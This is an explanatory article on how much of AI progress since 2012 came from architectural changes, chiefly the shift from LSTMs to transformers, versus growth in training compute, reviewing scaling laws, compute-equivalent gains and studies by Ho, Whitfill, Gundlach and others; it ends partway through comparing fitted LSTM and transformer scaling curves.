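# How much architecture has mattered relative to compute in AI progress

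## What counts as architecture, and how its share is measured

Modern artificial intelligence is built on neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A computer tunes a network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, by working through examples. A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and the way they connect. AI systems have improved enormously since 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Since then, developers have trained networks with far more computation. They have also changed the architecture, most visibly after 2017, when a design called the transformer began to replace the recurrent networks that had dominated work on language. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from each change, partly because they define architecture differently and partly because there is more than one way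 to calculate each change's share.

Growth in compute is easier to document than architecture's contribution. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, usually counted as floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. In May 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has a highly cited paper, set a record on a recognized benchmark, is historically important or underlies a widely used product. A later Epoch AI fit to 428 notable models gives 4.7-fold a year, and in November 2026 its *Trends in AI* dashboard listed fivefold a year for frontier language models.

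Training compute that grows fourfold a year increases about a million-fold in a decade. AlexNet took an estimated 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and the original transformer took 7.4 × 10^18. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, a billion times as much as AlexNet.

### What belongs to the architecture

Size (the number of parameters), training data, hardware (the chips and the software that drives them) and the training recipe all changed along with architecture. The training recipe covers the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples), the learning rate (how large those adjustments are), the starting values of the parameters, and similar settings. One architecture can come in many sizes. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same structure, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 used about 160 times as much training compute.

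Some components are borderline cases. Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers to keep them in a workable range. Position encodings give the network information about word order. A tokenizer cuts text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, before the network receives it. Under the structural definition, normalization and position encodings are architecture because they are operations inside the network, while the tokenizer belongs with the data. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, also describes normalization and position encodings under model architecture and its tokenizer under training data.

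Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later used different categories in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They grouped normalization and position encodings with optimizers and learning-rate schedules as "training-recipe and component changes". Their example of an architectural change is the move from one family of networks to another. They left tokenizers out of their totals because they considered their only estimate, a 1.68-fold saving, too uncertain.

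*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single quantity, algorithmic progress, that covers architecture, optimizers and software. It also includes better data, because the method cannot separate the effect of better text from that of better use of text. For that reason, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter calls the quantity "software progress" instead.

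Whether normalization and position encodings count as architecture makes little difference to the totals, since Gundlach and colleagues measured less than a twofold gain from each. The classification of data quality matters more, because anyone who treats a figure for algorithmic or software progress as a figure for architecture may be crediting the network's structure with gains that came from cleaner training text.

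### How an LSTM and a transformer process a sentence

In the sentence "The dogs behind the old fence are barking", a network that predicts each word from the words before it has to use "dogs" and disregard the nearer "fence" to choose "are" over "is". Each word is one token in this example, and both kinds of network begin by turning every token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers.

A recurrent network then goes through the words in order. The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is the recurrent type that dominated language modeling before 2017. At step t it combines the vector for the current word with a hidden state, h, left over from the previous step. It also carries a memory, c, and controls it with gates, which are sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state:

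- The forget gate f scales down the old contents of the memory.
- The input gate i scales the new content g that the current word contributes.
- The output gate o determines how much of the memory passes into the new hidden state.

In symbols, c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t, and h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t), where tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The model predicts the next word from h_t. In the example, information about "dogs" enters at the second step and must last through the updates for "behind", "the", "old" and "fence" to help the model predict "are".

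A recurrent network cannot begin step t until it has the hidden state from step t−1. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many operations the hardware can perform at once. Developers can process many texts in parallel, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that limited memory restricts this for long texts, where the delay is greatest.

Attention offers another route. It is an operation that lets a network draw on any position in a sequence according to its content, and researchers had already added it to recurrent networks before 2017. The transformer drops the recurrence and relies on self-attention, in which a sequence attends to itself. From its own vector, each position computes a query, a key and a value. The position of "fence", where the network predicts the next word, compares its query with the keys of all positions up to its own by taking dot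 products. It divides these scores by the square root of the key length d_k, turns them into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and adds up the values with those weights. For all positions together:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

After successful training, "dogs" can receive a large weight, and its information arrives in one step, whatever the distance. The original transformer ran eight such operations in parallel in each attention layer, then applied a small feed-forward network at every position. It had two halves, one for reading the source sentence and one for writing the translation, with six layers in each. The design needs position encodings because a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs.

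During training the whole sentence is available in advance, so a transformer can compute its predictions for every position at once, provided that no position uses later words. A mask enforces this condition by setting the attention scores of later words to minus infinity before the softmax. The computation then reduces to a few large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors well. The layers still run one after another, but their number does not grow with the length of the text. For a text of n tokens, a recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations proportional to n, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number. A transformer loses this advantage when it generates new text, because each token depends on the ones before it and the model must produce them one at a time.

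Self-attention allows parallel processing but requires comparing every position in a text with every other. For a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, the arithmetic in a self-attention layer grows as n² · d and that in a recurrent layer as n · d². At the original transformer's d of 512, ignoring constant factors, self-attention needs an eighth as much arithmetic as recurrence for a text of 64 tokens and eight times as much for one of 4,096. A FLOP count includes this arithmetic but not the time spent waiting for sequential steps, so two training runs with equal FLOP can differ greatly in duration. Any measure in FLOP therefore captures compute that an architecture saves but can miss compute that it makes usable through parallelism.

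### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

Researchers usually judge a language model by its loss, where lower is better. To compute it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

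A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the resources spent. The one that Ho and colleagues start from comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla study after the model it produced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and which no model can remove. The second term is the error due to the network's finite size, and the third is the error due to the finite amount of data. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to real training runs. With the Chinchilla values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should reach a loss of about 2.58. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss should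 fall to about 2.13, which halves the part above E from 0.89 to 0.44.

A rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters, takes about four more operations, for a total of six. The smaller model above needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and the larger one a hundred times more, so in this range a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss.

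If a developer always splits the compute budget optimally between parameters and data, the formula simplifies to a power law in compute, L − E = k/C^a, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A better architecture could lower the whole line (a smaller k) or make it steeper (a larger a), and much of the later dispute is about which of these the transformer did.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains achieved since a reference date. If better methods since 2014 have cut the compute needed for a given result a hundredfold, a run of 10^22 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP in 2014 terms. Ho and colleagues build this into the scaling law by replacing N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. Their main formula assumes that models published on the same date have the same multiplier, whatever their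 size. They also tried letting the scaling law's exponents change over time, which fitted the data almost as well.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The multiplier for a single innovation is its compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined it for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The procedure carries over to architecture:

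1. Train a model with compute C without the innovation and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the innovation, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the innovation would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Every run has to make the best use of its budget, or gains over a badly tuned baseline will be mistaken for progress. Davidson and colleagues added that the result is relative to a particular family of models, and that gains from an innovation may interact with gains from scale.

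Gundlach and colleagues addressed that interaction by treating the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. The new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. The gain is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C and scale-dependent if it changes with C.

As an invented example, suppose an old design's loss exceeds the floor by 2 × c^−0.10, where c is compute in units of 10^18 FLOP. A "shifted" design has a parallel curve, 2 × (4c)^−0.10, and a "steeper" design follows 2 × c^−0.15.

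| Compute c | Old design: loss above floor | Shifted design: loss above floor | Steeper design: loss above floor | Gain of shifted design | Gain of steeper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 4 | 100 |

The entry is 10 because the old design needs a budget of c = 1,000 to reach 1.00, which is 10 times the c = 100 that the steeper design needs. In function notation this is f(1,000) = 10, because the argument is the old design's budget. The shifted design's gain stays at 4 throughout.

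Below c = 1 the order reverses, and at c = 0.01 the old design needs a tenth of the steeper design's compute. A laboratory that compared all three at c = 1 would pick the shifted design and drop the steeper one, even though the shifted design needs 25 times as much compute as the steeper one at c = 10,000.

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless its author names the reference model. Suppose developers adopt the steeper design, invent nothing further, and quadruple their compute every year. Their gain over the old design doubles annually, but their gain over the steeper design itself stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues found the same contrast when they used fitted curves to measure the gain from transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only part of the network for each token. With compute growing along its historical trend, the gain over an LSTM grew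 by about 63 percent a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stayed at twofold.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance level chosen as the target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured progress in image recognition by the compute needed to match AlexNet, and found that it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy and 0.67 months for 88 percent. When the target is easy, early designs soon reach it with more compute, so better algorithms appear to contribute little. An early design may be unable to reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, in which case better algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress.

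Researchers get the curves either by analyzing published results or by running experiments. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to about 230 published language models. Their data cover a decade of real systems, but new methods and larger runs tended to arrive together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component and measure the loss in efficiency. Ablations isolate causes better, but theirs used small networks, and the separate gains did not multiply as the usual arithmetic assumes. The product of the individual estimates, from LSTM to modern transformer, was 21.7-fold, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold.

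### From gains to shares

Gains multiply, so architecture's share of progress is usually calculated with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose that over some period compute grew a million-fold, a new architecture brought a tenfold gain, and everything else brought a hundredfold gain. Effective compute then grew 10^9-fold. Compute accounted for six of the nine powers of ten, or 67 percent, and architecture for one, or 11 percent. Ho and colleagues use this method to compare a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with the growth of physical compute.

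Any weakness in the estimated gains carries over into the logarithmic share. If the tenfold figure came from a small experiment and the true gain at the end of the period was a thousandfold, architecture's share becomes three powers of ten out of eleven, or 27 percent. The history is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from the scale at which the gain was measured.

Another method works directly on performance, and it comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint profit among partners. Take a test on which accuracy depends on both factors as follows (the numbers are again invented):

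| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 40% | 50% |
| New architecture | 45% | 80% |

The total improvement is 40 points. If the architecture changes first, it accounts for 5 points and compute for the other 35. If compute grows first, it accounts for 10 points and the architecture for 30. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which here is 17.5 points (44 percent) for architecture and 22.5 points (56 percent) for compute. Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to algorithms, compute and data, which have six possible orders. They attributed 25 to 71 percent of the improvement to algorithms, depending on which pair of models they compared.

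The Shapley value has the advantage that its shares always add up to exactly the total, and factors with interchangeable effects get equal shares. No other rule satisfies the full set of such conditions. But these are fairness conditions, suited to splitting a bill, and a historian of technology has no particular reason to accept them.

The problem is clearest when two factors work only together. Suppose every cell in the table were 40 percent except the one for new architecture and large compute, which was 80. Whichever factor is added last would be credited with all 40 points, so each factor's Shapley value would be 50 percent of the improvement. The split would be the same for any two factors with this pattern, even if one took a weekend to invent and the other cost a billion dollars. Measuring each factor by how much would be lost without it gives a different answer. Removing either one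 would lose the whole improvement, so each is responsible for 100 percent.

Logarithmic shares do no better here. At small compute, the new architecture saves no compute, so its gain is 1 and the logarithm of that gain is zero. At large compute, the old architecture may not reach 80 percent with any amount of compute, in which case the gain has no finite value. Gundlach and colleagues note this case in their definitions, where f is undefined if the older algorithm levels off.

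Real architectures presumably lie somewhere between independence and this extreme. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for the transformer could be too low if the transformer also gave developers a productive way to use more compute, because they would then attribute the improvement from that extra compute to scaling.

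## The view that compute did most of the work

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge of a problem, and by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their compute budget as fixed can improve results only by adding knowledge, which works for a while. But far more compute becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and the built-in knowledge tends to make methods less able to use it.

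Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks that have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

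Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives no estimate of how much compute contributed to AI progress, and it leaves room for architecture. It mentions convolution, which is an architectural idea, and Sutton wrote of compute becoming available "and a means was found to put it to good use". A supporter of the transformer could say that it was such a means. The essay is therefore better evidence against building human knowledge into AI systems than against the importance of architecture.

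### Depth and width at a fixed size

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss of transformers fell as a smooth power law in parameters, data and compute. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" held the number of parameters fixed and varied the network's proportions. A standard transformer with n layers and vectors of length d (its width) has about 12 · n · d² parameters, so a shallower network of the same size has to be wider. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The loss changed only slightly over a 40-fold range in the ratio of width to depth. The number of attention heads and the size of the feed-forward layers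 also mattered little. The exceptions were networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions.

In the same paper, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so making up a 3 percent difference in loss takes about 1.8 times as much compute. That increase is very small compared with the growth in compute budgets.

A more serious limit is that all these networks apply the same operations, so the finding is about a transformer's proportions, not the choice to use one. When Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text, the LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but worse on later ones. The finding is also limited to loss. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) summarizes later experiments in which depth had an unusually strong effect once researchers adapted the models to particular tasks.

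### A formula fitted to a decade of language models

The most thorough attempt to divide the credit is the study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the publication date, number of parameters, training data size, and perplexity on a standard text, all of which the analysis needed. The standard texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older benchmark. To keep a few papers from dominating, they used at most three models from each paper in the main fit, which removed about 50 more.

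Their formula adds a yearly efficiency term to each part of the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year · (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. The irreducible loss E is missing because the data were insufficient to estimate it well. If α_year is positive, the error due to finite size shrinks every year even for a network that stays the same size, as if it had gained parameters. The effective number of parameters then doubles every (α/α_year) · ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data every (β/β_year) · ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates.

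The central estimates are α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. With these values, effective parameters double in about 12 years, effective data in about 9 months, and effective compute in just under 9 months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the data. The median doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

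The overall rate of progress is more reliable than its division into parameters and data. Taken at face value, the two yearly terms imply that nearly all the progress was in the use of data, a category that includes cleaner text, but neither term is statistically significant by itself. In the resamples, one tends to rise when the other falls, and only their combination is stable. The overall rate also held up across different formulas. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

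One extrapolation gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth.

Compute's lead is less certain than the round numbers suggest. Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while the ends of the estimate's interval give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. If compute grew a million-fold, its share could be from 45 to 73 percent. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

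They calculated Shapley values as well. The results for some of their pairs of models are as follows, with parameters and data added together under scaling:

| Earlier model | Later model | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
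| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The widely quoted finding that scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement comes from such pairs. The range is the spread between pairs, not a margin of error. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the figure covers growth in both compute and training data. Scaling accounts for a larger share in the later pairs, and Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved.

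### How much of the gain came from the transformer

To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a constant factor that multiplies both error terms for transformers only. They fitted it to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The transformer lowered the reducible loss by 4.6 percent, with an interval of 3.0 to 7.0 percent.

Matching that small reduction would take a lot more compute, because in this fit a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by only about 5 percent. Across the resamples, the median compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Ho and colleagues divided the logarithm of 7 by the logarithm of 20,000 and concluded that the transformer brought about 20 percent of all algorithmic gains, or nearly two years' worth.

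The 7.2-fold gain accounts for about 8 percent of the total growth in effective compute, including growth in compute itself, and the upper end of the interval, 45.7-fold, accounts for 16 percent. Training budgets were growing 4.1-fold a year, so developers could have matched a 7.2-fold gain by waiting about 17 months, and a 45.7-fold gain by waiting less than three years. These figures are the best quantitative support for treating the transformer as a one-time saving.

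A direct comparison in machine translation seems at first to give a much larger number. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute to match Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system from 2014. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers matched its score in English-to-French translation after 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, about 20 percent of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

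However, the two systems are three years apart, and other methods improved in that time. Google's GNMT, a recurrent system from 2016, is a closer predecessor. Training it took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and a transformer matched it with about a ninth of that. This roughly ninefold reduction is close to the factor of 7.2 from the statistical fit, although neither translation figure separates the effect of the architecture from that of changes in the training recipe.

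Hernandez and Brown nevertheless remained unsure whether compute or efficiency had the bigger effect. They estimated that between 2012 and 2018, compute for the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency in image recognition improved 25-fold. But an efficiency gain can be measured only at a level of performance that an older system has already reached. The first system to reach a new level may have saved far more compute, and nobody observes that saving because nobody uses the older method to get there. Hernandez and Brown guessed, for example, that DQN, an early game-playing network, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach the level of the Go program AlphaGo. The 61-fold figure has the same limitation, since it refers to a level of translation that an LSTM had already achieved.

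### Evidence from recent models

In newer data, compute also accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, while the compute used to train the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold. Scaling accounted for 77 percent of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88 percent at the end.

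The result is weaker away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the differences in performance. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Their data begin five years after the transformer appeared, when it was already the standard design. The data can show that compute drove progress among mostly transformer models, but they provide little evidence of how much the switch from recurrent networks contributed.

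### One multiplier for every size

The assumption that all models from one date share a multiplier limits what Ho and colleagues can show about architecture.

The main version of their formula has no separate term for the transformer, so it spreads the transformer's contribution evenly over the years. In the table above, algorithms get 21 percent of the improvement from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer. That share would have been the same if the 2018 model had been an LSTM with the same publication date, parameter count and data. The Shapley shares are therefore evidence about algorithms in general over a decade and cannot show that the transformer mattered little.

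The version with a transformer term has a related problem. The term lowers the loss by the same proportion at every size, so the compute-equivalent gain can hardly change with scale. The estimated gain is 6.6 for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 for 10^25, but this near-constancy comes from the formula rather than from evidence about transformers. The 10^25 figure is also an extrapolation, since about 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. If the advantage over recurrent networks grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found in small experiments, the true gain at the frontier could be much larger.

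Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed around the transformer's arrival. They let the rate differ before and after a cutoff, and tried cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017, but only slightly faster after the other cutoffs. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speedup, and noted that they could have missed a modest one with the data they had.

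New algorithms and larger amounts of compute arrived together, so a statistical fit can separate their effects only by using unusual cases, such as recurrent networks trained with very large amounts of compute. Few such cases exist because researchers had little reason to train those networks. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis without transformers, the central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months and so did not rule out a decline in efficiency.

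Even a more precise fit would not show whether part of the million-fold growth in compute improved models only because of the transformer, a possibility they concede.

### Selection bias and the reply

Parker Whitfill (2025) raised another objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. The amount of data is therefore correlated with differences in algorithm quality that the formula leaves out.

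Whitfill simplified the problem to the data term alone. In logarithms, the true relationship is:

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

Here ε measures how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the average for that date. Ho and colleagues estimated the equation without the last term and took β_year/β as the rate of progress. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they use less data, the bias is in the opposite direction.

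Firms that are good at collecting data are probably good at algorithms too. But a firm with better algorithms may be able to lead the market without scaling up as much as its rivals.

Whitfill simulated how large the bias could be, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The method estimated 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact values depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

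To judge the direction of the real bias, Whitfill compared two estimates of β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, while the study of published models gives about 0.04. Their ratio suggests that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms would shrink to about threefold, and compute would account for nearly all the progress. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and, in the summary post *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, "weak evidence".

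There is good reason to doubt the factor of nine. The experimental exponent describes how fast the loss approaches its floor, but the formula fitted to published models has no floor. In the earlier Chinchilla example, a hundredfold increase in compute halved the loss above the floor but lowered the total loss by only 17 percent, so a formula without a floor needs a much smaller exponent to fit the same data. Leaving out the floor would also shrink β_year, and the ratio of the two would stay roughly the same. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding a floor hardly changed their exponents. But they estimated that floor to be practically zero, so the check could not reveal much. They preferred the explanation that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look alike.

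Anson Ho, the study's first author, accepted the main criticism in an essay for Epoch AI. Ho called the assumption of equal software across laboratories "clearly false" and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but it made little difference to the results. With updated data, the central estimate remained a threefold gain a year, but the 95 percent interval widened to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it accounts for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute at the central estimate, and for 25 to 78 percent across the interval.

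Ho still believes progress is fast, since several methods point to gains of several-fold a year. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year once post-training (training after the main run) is included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper from Ho's group, gives a main estimate of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. At any of these rates, algorithms would have improved faster than compute grew.

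The MIRI analysis conflicts with the frontier results partly because the researchers measured different things. It tracks the model that reaches a given level of performance with the least compute. Mertens and colleagues also found large savings by that measure, with the compute needed for a fixed, low MMLU-Pro score falling 50-fold among major developers. In their data, however, compute was still the main factor in reaching new levels of performance.

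The balance may have shifted since, even at the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, adds that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, though compute may still be the most important resource for research. As with the other estimates, algorithms could account for a larger share of progress without architecture doing so.

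## The view that the transformer's advantage grows with compute

Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer, using a formula in which the gain is almost the same at every compute budget. Other researchers think the gain grows, because a transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as training compute increases. On that view, switching from LSTMs reduced the compute needed by a moderate factor at 2017 budgets and by a factor of several hundred at 2023 budgets, even without further changes to the design.

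### Early comparisons

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs and transformers of equal size, using a context of 1,024 tokens, and found that the LSTMs fell behind only on later tokens. Larger transformers also improved more quickly than smaller ones as the context grew longer. This suggests that the gap might widen with scale because extra parameters help a transformer use distant words, while an LSTM still has to carry those words in a limited memory. But the study compared models by number of parameters, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain.

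Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared the two architectures by compute, though on speech. They used 23,000 hours of voice commands from Amazon's Alexa, divided into 100 frames per second. Each network read the frames in order and predicted the next ones. The networks differed only in their middle part, which was either an LSTM or a transformer.

LSTMs and transformers approached the same irreducible loss. The loss above that floor fell as C^−0.167 for LSTMs and C^−0.197 for transformers, where C is training compute. Halving this excess loss therefore took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but with these exponents, every hundredfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency relative to the LSTM by about 2.3.

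In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at a low compute budget but helps a lot at a high one, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent, partly because of the speech result, and put its gain at 20 to 50 times.

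Sanderson and colleagues derived that range from the translation results in the original transformer paper, not from training LSTMs. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, against 7.7 × 10^19 for an earlier system, a ratio of 23. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and did about as well as an ensemble of convolutional networks that took 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. An ensemble is a compute-heavy baseline because it combines several networks, and convolutional networks, unlike LSTMs, are not recurrent. Hernandez and Brown had estimated that the transformer needed only about nine times less compute than GNMT, a recurrent system. Two ratios at similar amounts of compute also cannot show whether the gain grows.

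Sanderson and colleagues did test smaller changes, in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning that it nearly doubled the compute needed, and 0.96 in the larger one. This increase fits their classification of sparse attention as compute-dependent. But the combined gain from three changes they considered compute-independent fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold between the same two sizes. Two sizes are too few to separate a trend from noise, and none of these runs compared the transformer with an LSTM.

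Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, drew a stronger conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suggesting that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. The study's own estimates put their share at 86 to 89 percent on a logarithmic scale. Josephson also argued that laboratories need large budgets to discover such advances. Tom Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of high-end chips, probably enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects.

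### Scaling experiments on language

Gundlach and colleagues ran the missing comparison on language. They published it in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They trained three kinds of network on the same web text:

- The LSTM has a single layer and mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017. Its sizes range from about 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters.
- The "modern" transformer includes the main changes that developers adopted after 2017. Its sizes range from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.
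- The "retro" transformer covers the same sizes but reverts the position encoding, normalization, activation function and learning-rate schedule to older versions.

For each kind, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 widths and used the best values to set the learning rate for every size. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

They estimated an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, from 10^16 FLOP upward:

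LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^−0.067

Retro transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 · C^−0.089

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^−0.093

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

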